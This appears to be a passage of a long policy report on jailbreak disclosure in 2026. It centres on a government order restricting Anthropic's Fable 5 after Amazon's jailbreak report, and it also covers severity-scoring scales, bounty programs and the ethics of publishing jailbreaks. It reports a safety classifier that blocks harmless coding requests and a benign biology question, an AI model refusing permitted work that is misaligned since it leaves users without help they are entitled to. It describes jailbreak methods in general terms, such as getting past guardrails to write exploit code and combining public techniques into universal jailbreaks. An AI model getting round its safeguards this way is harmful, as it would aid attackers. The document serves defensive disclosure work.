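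The company ran these tests on its own product when it badly wanted to resume selling it. But others can repeat the tests, and Amazon and the government had the same report, so a false result would have been easy to expose. About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter organized by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Their support is weaker evidence than it might appear from their number. As Moussouris acknowledged, her colleagues hadn't read the report, so they could vouch for what AI models in general can do but not for what Amazon had found.

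Two doubts remain about Anthropic's account. The first is whether the flaws were hard enough to find to be a good test. If weaker models can find them too, they were fairly easy to find, and they don't show how the technique would have done on harder ones. To learn whether the jailbreak unlocked the abilities that made Mythos dangerous, someone would have to try it on flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such abilities, but it doesn't describe a test of that kind.

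The other doubt is about the exploit code. Anthropic later published a list of the requests that Fable 5's classifiers should stop. The company classes finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk, and allows much of the work in that category. But it classes developing exploits as high-risk, and means to block all work in that category until it has better ways of limiting access to people it trusts. Code that demonstrates an exploit seems to belong in the high-risk category, even if a weaker model could have written it. Anthropic was therefore a little generous to itself in describing the whole episode as "routine defensive cybersecurity work".

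### Whether Anthropic refused to act

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side in a post on X the day after the shutdown. According to Tom's Hardware, he said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks wrote that the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

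Sacks probably knew what officials had asked for, but his post is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the jailbreak was. The directive gave no technical details either. On June 12 Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had worked out on its own which report prompted the order.

Nobody seems to dispute that Anthropic kept Fable 5 running while officials were asking it to stop. According to a *Politico* account summarized in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, Amodei argued in three phone calls that the bypass didn't let people use the model without its guardrails. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by taking the report seriously and pausing access.

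The claim that Anthropic "refused to fix" the problem is harder to assess. Anthropic announced its fix on June 30, after more than two weeks of work, so it probably could not have met a 90-minute deadline without switching the model off. It could have done that for a few days while it studied the report. But Anthropic believed the finding was trivial, and that withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding would set a standard no developer could meet.

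Sacks had asked Anthropic to block only one jailbreak, but *Wired* reported a broader demand that it block them all. That demand is impossible to meet. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, as Resilient Cyber explains. (NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which sent the directive.) Whatever officials first asked for, they lifted the controls after Anthropic had blocked one technique. Anthropic said in its announcement that day that it expected more jailbreaks.

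The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. Nolan lists worries about unauthorized Chinese access among the reported causes. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic and asked whether national security was the real reason for the decision. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. An unnamed official also complained to Axios that Anthropic had consulted Moussouris, whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat". Her politics are irrelevant to whether she read the report correctly, but Anthropic chose her and had no reason to pick someone likely to disagree.

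None of this proves that the order was a pretext. Within a day, officials had heard from at least six companies about the model, and a related model could carry out cyberattacks by itself, so a cautious person might have wanted to pause it. The government's case is weaker because it never showed the public or, according to Anthropic, the company why this jailbreak was worse than the ones already in the model's documentation.

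### The new classifier and its cost to other users

To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Users whose requests are blocked get a notice and an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

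The 99% figure applies to one technique. It doesn't mean that 99% of jailbreaks fail, and someone with a different technique may do better.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. It gave a number for the benefit but not for the increase in harmless requests blocked, so nobody outside the company can compare the two. The omission stands out because Anthropic had measured the same thing for its earlier classifiers, down to 0.05%.

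Moussouris had predicted in June that Anthropic could not "meaningfully" fix the behavior and would weaken the model for defenders if it tried. She was too pessimistic about the technique itself, which Anthropic blocked, but she was right about the effect on defenders. She points out in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defense. Large companies may get access to Mythos 5, but most organizations never will, and they will have to do that work with a weaker model whenever the classifier is triggered. Attackers can meanwhile use foreign models or models they run themselves, which American export controls don't reach.

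The blocking also affects people who aren't working on software. When Resilient Cyber's author asked Fable 5 for help finding recent papers about jailbreaks, the classifier redirected him to Opus 4.8. Moussouris mentions a question about bee flatulence that set off the filter for biological weapons. These are anecdotes from two people who already disliked the safeguards, but they show how a wide margin can affect users.

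An answer from Opus 4.8 is much better than no answer, and Anthropic argues that its wide margin allows it to offer the rest of the model's abilities to everyone. A programmer who gets slightly worse help with a bug is harmed only a little, but many programmers use the model, and some maintain software that other people's safety depends on. All of Fable's users also lose some privacy, because since launch Anthropic has kept their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks.

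This jailbreak led to stricter filters for everyone else, as critics of jailbreaking warn. But Anthropic thought the behavior the filters blocked was harmless, and it would probably have allowed that behavior or responded less strictly if the government had not restricted the model.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Everyone in the dispute used the word "jailbreak", but they disagreed widely about how serious the jailbreak was. In July Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The idea comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate conventional software flaws from 0 to 10.

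An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker, and the other two describe how soon it could cause trouble.

| Axis | What it asks | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts | Other tools or weaker models can do the same |
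| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task does it work on? | It works on many | It works on a single vulnerability, which scores 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does an attack take once someone has the technique? | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It is already public | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

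The first and third axes concern different kinds of skill. The first, capability gain, concerns skill in hacking. Output that helps only novices scores lower than output that speeds up an expert, and so does output with so many errors that an expert has to sort through it. The third, ease of weaponization, concerns skill in handling AI models. A jailbreak could therefore be very hard to perform and still help an expert hacker a great deal.

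The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below it. But if capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the finding CJS-0, no matter how easy or widely known it is.

A company may raise the calculated level but not lower it. It might raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak has uncovered a serious new flaw in widely used software, or if a repair will take a long time. Anthropic says it will begin deploying temporary defenses as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that somebody is using to cripple a power grid.

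Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in logging software that runs inside a huge number of other programs. The flaw became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's hypothetical, somebody jailbreaks a capable AI model into finding it at that time, when no other tool could have. The jailbreak would give an attacker something he couldn't get elsewhere, so capability gain would be above zero and the other three axes would count. The assessor might then raise the total because the flaw was critical and the software was used almost everywhere.

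If somebody jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, the attacker gains nothing, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. Capability gain is therefore zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even though the model did the same thing as in the earlier case.

Amazon's report would presumably be treated the same way. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could find the flaws and write the demonstration, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's shutdown produced no capability gain and was merely informational. Anthropic designed the scale while it was defending that conclusion, which is a reason for skepticism. Still, the reasoning is sound, because a jailbreak that provides only what is already widely available doesn't help an attacker much.

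Because the scale compares a model with other tools, a jailbreak will score lower as rival models improve, even if the attacks it makes possible do as much damage as before. If every developer's model would help with a certain kind of attack, a jailbreak that unlocked it in any one of them would be rated informational. The scale measures how much danger one model adds, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to patch a jailbreak. It doesn't measure the total danger, which a government might worry about.

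### Who does the scoring

The developer of a jailbroken model will usually be the first to score the jailbreak. The rule against lowering a score is a weak protection, because the same developer chooses the four numbers that produce it. Gleave's organization tests models for many of the leading developers before release, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers dispute the seriousness of even its findings and decide by themselves when to update their safeguards. Resilient Cyber compares letting AI developers run the scoring to letting software vendors run their own system for scoring vulnerabilities, which some do, and argues that an independent standards group should take over. It favors OWASP, a nonprofit that already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws. Resilient Cyber's author helped found that scoring project, and Anthropic is also represented in it.

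CNAS wants two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, to receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and judge its severity before anybody decides on a response. Two of its four proposed criteria, universality and diffusion, resemble Anthropic's breadth and discoverability. The third, "unlocks", measures how dangerous the output is, taking into account whether people could already get it elsewhere. The fourth, depth, has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft and covers whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or an agent working through a long task.

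Resilient Cyber complains that Anthropic's scale leaves out what the jailbroken model is connected to, so the same technique would score the same in a customer-service chatbot and in an agent that controls a company's servers. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), used to rate software flaws, had a similar weakness: its ratings didn't account for whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker could reach the affected machine. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped using CVSS to set repair deadlines.

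A government assessor has its own biases, as Warner's doubts about the Fable 5 order suggest. Ideally, someone who neither sells the model nor has the power to ban it would reproduce the jailbreak and publish the score with the reasons for it. That person could keep the prompt secret and still report which weaker models had done the same task.

### Why publishing a jailbreak raises its score

A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential may get zero. This makes sense as a measure of risk, because a technique is more dangerous when thousands of people have read about it than when only one researcher knows it.

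The scale works less well as an incentive. Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak privately, and the company gives it a low score and leaves it alone. If she then publishes it, the score goes up and the company has to take it more seriously, so the scale would have rewarded her for doing the riskier thing. The company could also blame her for the increase, although the weakness was there all along. Even if she stays silent, someone else may already have found the same technique and kept quiet for worse reasons.

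"Trusted" also needs a definition. Amazon would surely qualify, but a hobbyist who had never dealt with Anthropic might not, even if he had told nobody else about the jailbreak. A fairer rule would give both the same score if they kept the jailbreak equally private. It would also set a deadline for the company to reply, so that the hobbyist didn't have to publish to get an answer.

The scale covers only cybersecurity, so it can't be used to rate the parent's discovery about the children's chatbot. Anthropic also excludes techniques that get Claude to reveal its system prompt. It publishes those prompts itself, so it doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing them. OpenEvidence had sued over the same kind of disclosure.

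In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include several leading AI developers, proposed a rating system of its own modeled on CVSS. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026), the system grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria correspond closely to the first three of Anthropic's axes. Developers do not have to follow the proposal. A shared scale would make it harder for one company to set itself a lenient standard, but the companies that build the models would still have written the scale.

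### What an outsider can now set off

Since June 2026, jailbreakers who think about the consequences have had to consider that a finding could lead to everyone losing access to a model, as well as the risk to their own accounts and perhaps the chance that strangers will copy their prompts. Amazon's report was private, but the government's stated reasons did not depend on that, and attackers could use a published jailbreak more easily.

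A hobbyist's jailbreak probably has little chance of leading the government to restrict a model. Pliny announced his a day before Amazon called the White House, and no one has acknowledged any order resulting from it. Officials listened to Amazon, which sells computing to the government and whose chief executive could reach them by telephone. An administration official also told Axios that it didn't consider other models a national security threat, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. That standard excludes most hobbyist jailbreaks, at least until ordinary models reach the same level.

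If it did happen, the officials would bear most of the responsibility, but the hobbyist would bear some if he had posted a dangerous technique when he could have reported it first. Pliny withheld a technique in July.

Private reporting has also changed. Anthropic opened a HackerOne channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 and promised the government that it would quickly notify officials of any significant jailbreak it learned about. A researcher who tells only Anthropic may therefore be telling the US government too. That is reasonable if her finding could help someone attack a hospital, but she should know before she reports it that officials may be told. This matters especially if she isn't American, because the June directive would have cut off her access to the model even if Anthropic had found a way to keep serving its American customers.

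One person familiar with the events described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime", in which developers won't dare to cross the White House. Companies also have a new reason to jailbreak one another's models, because any company with good White House contacts could now try to have a rival's product withdrawn by reporting a jailbreak of it. The report might be accurate and the concern sincere, as Amazon's may have been. But without an agreed way to measure severity, officials would have trouble telling a serious warning from a commercial maneuver, and the rival's customers would lose access while officials investigated.

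## July to December 2026: Where to report a jailbreak, and whether to publish it

Someone who wants to report a jailbreak first has to find a company that will accept the report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 36% offered no way to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among the policies that addressed AI risks, 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks, 45% accepted reports of harmful answers in general, and 71% accepted reports of prompt injection. The parent may therefore have a better chance of having her report accepted if she reports what the chatbot told her rather than how she got past its safeguards.

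### Which developers accept jailbreak reports

The most open reporting channel at a leading developer is a HackerOne program that Anthropic launched as a result of the Fable 5 shutdown. It covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks in that model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a finding without signing an NDA and can report the same jailbreak to other companies whose models it affects. Finders may also publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. The program pays nothing. Someone who gets Claude to explain how to make a nerve agent has to apply to Anthropic's weapons bounty instead and sign its NDA.

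Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats the two kinds of jailbreak so differently because of outside pressure, not the severity of the risk, and the timing supports them. The difference is also partly defensible, because people who defend computer systems can respond to news of a cyber jailbreak by checking their own software for weak spots, and nobody can do the equivalent for a nerve agent. But that only justifies keeping the dangerous details secret, not requiring a finder to get Anthropic's consent before warning a second company.

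A hobbyist with a Fable 5 jailbreak has to negotiate the publication date with Anthropic, so the usefulness of the right to publish depends on how readily Anthropic agrees to one. Anthropic has more control over timing when it reports flaws in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy allows it to shorten the wait before publication if the details are already public or if defenders need them to deal with ongoing attacks. It can also lengthen the wait when a fix is unusually complicated to install.

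In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems but excluded jailbreaks. The bounty covers, for example, prompt injection that reliably hijacks someone else's AI agent and ways of evading an account ban. A hobbyist banned for a jailbreak could therefore, in principle, earn a reward for reporting a way around the ban.

OpenAI may make exceptions, case by case, for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. It doesn't want reports of rude language or of answers that anyone could find with a search engine. If the children's chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, the parent could argue that self-harm advice leads directly to user harm, but she would have trouble identifying a specific remedy. People with a universal biology jailbreak can apply to the private program that OpenAI made permanent in July (OpenAI, 2026).

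Microsoft comes closest to having a place for the parent's report, if the chatbot is a Microsoft product. It considers reports of harmful content, including self-harm, hate speech, and weapons information that isn't readily available to the public. In deciding whether to investigate, it looks at how detailed the answer was, whether the information was available elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the model. It gives severity ratings to conventional flaws but not to these reports. Its security team can't accept material showing child sexual abuse, which people have to report through other Microsoft channels.

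Meta limits its bounty for language models to privacy and security problems, such as leaked training data, and sends other feedback elsewhere. People whose jailbreaks are turned away by the developers can still sell them to 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty program. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails. OpenAI's biology reward is much larger, at $50,000, but most jailbreaks could not win it.

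### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

In October 2025 Google announced a bounty of up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products that excluded jailbreaks. Google said the program's main purpose was to encourage and promptly reward reports of security flaws and abuse, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It didn't think a bounty was "the right format for addressing content-related issues". It has also said that fixing such issues takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" (quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave). Google asks people to report bad answers through its products' feedback tools, with details of the model and the context.

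Part of this is sensible. Google (2023) had already ruled out rewards for getting a model to answer a harmful question when the answer was available online, since such an answer adds little danger. Open bounties have also become harder to run. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) describes an industry struggling with so many AI-generated reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, a global program, temporarily stopped taking submissions. A reward for every forbidden answer would probably attract far more reports, judging by how often contestants in Gray Swan's 2025 contest succeeded.

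But these are reasons not to pay, and a company can accept reports without paying for them, as Anthropic does for cyber jailbreaks. The feedback tools are also a poor substitute for a reporting channel. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but they had nowhere to describe the method and got no acknowledgement. A separate form for unlawful content warned that Google might not act on the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, because some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples.

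A thumbs-down might be enough for a parent reporting one terrible answer from Gemini, but it is nearly useless for an unaffiliated researcher who has found a technique that produces hundreds of them.

### The e-mail to xAI and the fear of liability

xAI, as the maker of Grok then called itself, kept jailbreaks out of its bounty and asked people to e-mail them to its safety team. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that team a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received an automated reply and nothing else. xAI's *Trust & Safety* page promises that the company takes every report seriously.

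Somebody at xAI may have read the message and fixed the weakness without telling him. But someone who reports a jailbreak and hears nothing can't tell whether the company fixed it or never read the e-mail, and still has to decide whether to warn anyone else.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that such silence can have a legal motive. If a company records that its model will help with a chemical weapon, and somebody later uses the model for that purpose, the victims' lawyers could cite the record as evidence of negligence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that this prospect might discourage developers from documenting risks. As evidence that developers worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced models. OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026, then backed away after a public outcry. Anthropic lobbied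 against it from the start.

This argument better explains why a company would offer no channel for reporting jailbreaks than why it would ignore a report it had invited. The automated reply shows that Barton-Cooper's e-mail arrived, so a plaintiff's lawyer could use it whether or not anyone at xAI read it. A company that received the warning and did nothing would look worse in court than one that had acted on it. An understaffed safety team would explain the silence just as well. The incentive is still bad, because a company that never invites reports has less to explain later.

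### One report for many companies

Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so the finder has to deal with all of these arrangements at once. In March 2025, Longpre, who had led the safe harbor proposal a year earlier, and 33 co-authors addressed this problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarizes the paper's three requests. The paper asks testers to write standardized flaw reports. It asks developers to accept reports of safety problems as well as security flaws, and to refrain from legal action unless there is evidence that the tester broke their rules. It also asks for a new Disclosure Coordination Center to pass each report to everyone affected by the flaw.

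A flaw report resembles a software tester's bug report. It identifies the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies the flaw violates. If the flaw is a bad answer, the finder should also measure how often the model gives it, because answers vary and one screenshot may show a fluke. But repeated testing exposes the finder to more risk. To learn that a prompt works 40 times in 100, she has to send it 100 times, and each attempt may count against her account.

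For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and public databases of AI failures. Many AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The forms asked for between 7 and 53 pieces of information, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Developers said they need to know which version of a model the finder used and how they accessed it, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Only two forms asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, although the people who receive reports said they needed this to decide which reports to handle first.

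Their remedy, FLARE-AI, is a free online form that anyone can use to report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. It has up to 30 questions, six of them required, and hides any that don't apply. It then produces a report in a standard format that the recipients' software can read. The finder can download the report and send it himself, or choose recipients from a list of developers, agencies and databases. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, partly because a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

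One of the form's first questions is whether the flaw involves sexual material about children, real or synthetic. If it does, the form directs the finder to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report, because possessing or sending the evidence can be a crime. Only one of the 12 existing systems had guidance on this.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced the release of FLARE-AI on July 1 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. FLARE-AI was still a demonstration at the time and delivered reports to only a few organizations. Zhu and colleagues estimated that notifying a dozen organizations by hand could take a day or more, so FLARE-AI would save substantial time if the rest joined.

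FLARE-AI also connects to the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate fixes for ordinary software. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC specialists will review reports from FLARE-AI and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue public notes and the identification numbers that security teams use to track flaws.

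None of this protects the person who finds a jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a reporting system does not settle the hard questions about researchers' liability. Anonymity may not help much, because a company that receives a working prompt can search its records for the account that used it.

### Two jailbreaks that CERT/CC passed on

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) had handled jailbreaks before FLARE-AI existed. In early 2025 David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle each reported a jailbreak that worked on most of the popular chatbots with almost no change in wording. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211) lists eight services affected by Kuzsmar's jailbreak, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and seven affected by Liddle's.

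CERT/CC notified five of the developers on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published its note on April 25, which gave the first group 50 days to respond and X only 17. The note describes the techniques in general terms, without a ready-made prompt. It credits both men by name for work that a bounty NDA might have kept secret forever. Because they reported through CERT/CC, neither had to track down seven safety teams.

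It is harder to tell what the companies did. A coordinator can make sure that they receive a report, but it can't make them answer. According to the note, various companies provided statements and changed their services to stop the jailbreaks. But of the seven companies with entries in the note, only DeepSeek has a statement there. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in its system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. Microsoft has no entry, although its Copilot is on the list of affected services.

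CERT/CC considered both jailbreaks low in severity on their own and was more concerned that they worked on so many systems. Their low severity and wide reach made them good candidates for a public note. Publishing a jailbreak that got eight chatbots to help with a biological weapon would have needed much more caution.

### The proposal for a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization that specializes in jailbreak reports. It would accept reports all year and grade them by a single public standard, and outside experts would check whether the model's answers were really dangerous. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and keep the finding confidential for a limited period while the developers fixed the flaw. Afterwards it would help the finder publish and pay the finder from a fund supported by the developers.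 It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

Those statistics might be the most valuable part. Customers choosing between two chatbots currently can't compare how quickly the developers respond to reports. With the statistics, a developer that took six months to fix problems its rivals fixed in a week would have to explain the delay.

The plan has some drawbacks. The clearinghouse would check every finder's identity and require an NDA, though a narrower one than the bounties use. Many hobbyists are known only by a pseudonym and might stay away. The clearinghouse would also have to keep a collection of dangerous jailbreaks secure, which FLARE-AI avoids by not storing any. It would depend on funding from the companies it graded.

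Notifying governments is also risky, because officials might restrict a model as they did Fable 5. The clearinghouse could reduce that risk by sending its severity grade with the finding, so that officials wouldn't have to rely on a phone call from a competitor.

As of August 2026, the clearinghouse was only a proposal, but some of its parts already exist. CERT/CC can coordinate disclosure among many companies, and the Frontier Model Forum has an agreement under which its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to reveal how much they use that agreement. Until they do, someone who reports a jailbreak to one member can't assume that the others will learn of it.

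### Whether criminals rely on published jailbreaks

The case against publishing depends on the assumption that dangerous people will read what hobbyists post. There is some evidence that such people use jailbreaks. According to the reports that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite, Boko Haram's jailbreaking lessons are for troubleshooting weapons, designing new explosive devices and planning attacks, and some former members said without hesitation that they would use chemical or biological weapons. These reports, like the ones about Russian cybercriminals, are second-hand and don't show whether anyone copied a prompt from the internet.

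Organized groups would probably find jailbreaks even if every hobbyist stopped posting. Instructors in a group that trains people in jailbreaking may have learned from public examples, but they don't need regular new posts to keep teaching. Some members of the Storm-2139 network, which Microsoft sued, built their own tools and supplied them to customers. Publishing a jailbreak seems more likely to help someone working alone who can paste a prompt but couldn't have written it.

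People can also combine published techniques into new jailbreaks. Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, all made by combining simple techniques that were already public. This supports caution, because posts that look harmless individually can be dangerous together. It also weakens the case against any single post, because if hundreds of universal jailbreaks are available to anyone willing to combine old techniques, one more changes very little.

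The harm in publishing a jailbreak depends on how many others are already known for that model. A criminal gains almost nothing from one more jailbreak for a model with hundreds of known weaknesses. He could gain a great deal from the first jailbreak to get useful biology answers out of a model that has resisted months of expert attack, so its finder should be far more reluctant to publish it.

### Where the comparison with software fails

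Coordinated disclosure works for software because the delay gives the company time to repair the flaw and customers time to install the repair, so attackers have much less left to attack when the details are published. Many jailbreaks don't fit this pattern, because changing a few words may make a blocked one work again, or the company may have no good repair. Publishing after the agreed delay could then be as dangerous as publishing on the first day.

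Jailbreaks differ from conventional flaws in degree. Anthropic blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, which is a useful repair. Some conventional flaws can't be repaired either. In June 2026 researchers published a hardware flaw in certain iPhones that no software update can remove, according to TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026). But unrepairable flaws are unusual in software, whereas anyone who finds a jailbreak should expect some version of it to keep working after a fix.

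A single jailbreak can also work on models that different companies built separately. Software companies usually share a flaw because they share code, as with Log4Shell, and they can search their products for that code. Kuzsmar's jailbreak worked on eight services. Microsoft's Copilot ran on OpenAI's models, but most of the other companies had built their own. A finder who tells only OpenAI and publishes after it fixes the flaw may expose several companies he never warned. He also can't easily identify everyone affected, because thousands of smaller products run on the same few models.

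A third difference, and the most important for the ethics of publication, is whether publishing helps the people at risk protect themselves. When a company leaves a software flaw open, publishing it lets customers turn off a feature or switch to another product. A weapons jailbreak endangers people who may never have used a chatbot, and knowing about it doesn't protect them. The parent's finding is more like a software flaw, because other parents can immediately take the chatbot away.

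### Publishing now, later or never

People who publish immediately can argue that a company will find it much harder to ignore a demonstration seen by thousands of people than an e-mail. Publication also lets other researchers check the claim and warns businesses that were about to build on the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't favor this approach for dangerous findings, but they acknowledge that people whom a company has treated badly sometimes publish to force a fix. They mention a researcher who recently published six flaws in Microsoft's products.

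The objection is that a working jailbreak is unusually easy to misuse. Turning a description of a software flaw into an attack often takes some skill, but an attacker can simply paste a prompt. If he does so before the company has responded, the finder has helped him, whatever the finder's motives. This objection is decisive when a jailbreak gives real help with weapons or attacks on hospitals, but weak when it only unblocks swearing.

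Coordinated disclosure avoids the worst of this by giving the company time to respond before publication, and the deadline keeps the company from suppressing the finding. It works less well if the company never replies, as happened with xAI, or if there is no fix to wait for. Finders also need to decide in advance what they will do when the deadline passes. A decent person shouldn't carry out a threat to publish a biological-weapons jailbreak on day 91, and the company may know that.

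That leaves permanent secrecy, which companies impose through bounty NDAs and some finders choose for themselves. The best argument for both is that nobody can take back a dangerous prompt once it is published. Publishing one usually brings only a little credit for the finder and some embarrassment for the company.

But secrecy protects people only until someone else finds the same jailbreak. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about security research, reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. The institute is exceptionally good at this, but a capable criminal group might manage it in weeks. If the finder tells nobody, the developer can't use those weeks to prepare. Secrecy also lets a company advertise safeguards that it knows have failed.

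Most of the disagreement disappears if finders treat the parts of a jailbreak separately, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed narrower NDA would. After a reasonable delay, finders can nearly always safely publish an outline, including whether the company replied. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, they should give the prompt and the harmful answers only to the affected developers and to people who can verify the claim, without setting a date to publish them. CERT/CC's note came close to this, and its readers lost little by not having the prompts.

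Pliny has sometimes publicized his findings and sometimes shown restraint. In August 2025 he announced on X that he had jailbroken OpenAI's GPT-OSS models almost as soon as they came out, and listed nerve agent and malware among the results. OpenAI had just started a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks in those models, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025), but he made the finding public instead of submitting it privately. A private report would have achieved less than usual, because OpenAI had published the models' weights and couldn't have repaired the copies that people had already downloaded.

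In July 2026 he claimed to have a universal jailbreak but didn't publish it. If the claim was true, withholding the prompt was the right decision, especially for someone whose reputation rests on publishing. But the developer can't fix the weakness unless it learns the technique some other way, and outsiders can't check the claim without seeing the evidence. Even without details, rivals and criminals learn from such an announcement that there is a universal jailbreak to find. A trusted third party that could confirm the finding, pass it to the developer and credit him publicly would have removed most of these drawbacks.

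The output a hobbyist posts may reveal little about how dangerous the prompt is. Someone who uses a new trick to get a filthy limerick may not know whether it also produces instructions for a bomb. They could find out by asking for the instructions, but that would be riskier for them and in some cases wrong. It is more sensible to post the limerick and withhold the prompt until the developer has had a chance to test what else it does. They lose very little by waiting, except perhaps being first. If the prompt is a minor variation on one that has been on Reddit for a year, they needn't worry much about posting it.

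An unaffiliated researcher should usually report to every affected developer, directly or through CERT/CC, and set a date for publishing her results without the working prompts. If she has found something that could contribute to mass deaths, she should keep the method confidential even if a company behaves badly, and complain publicly about that behavior instead.

The parent has the strongest case for speaking up soon. She should tell the seller and save the conversation. But if the chatbot is still discussing self-harm with children, she doesn't need to wait 90 days before warning other parents, because their children remain exposed in the meantime. She can describe what it told her without explaining how she got past its safeguards or repeating any detail that could hurt a child who read it.
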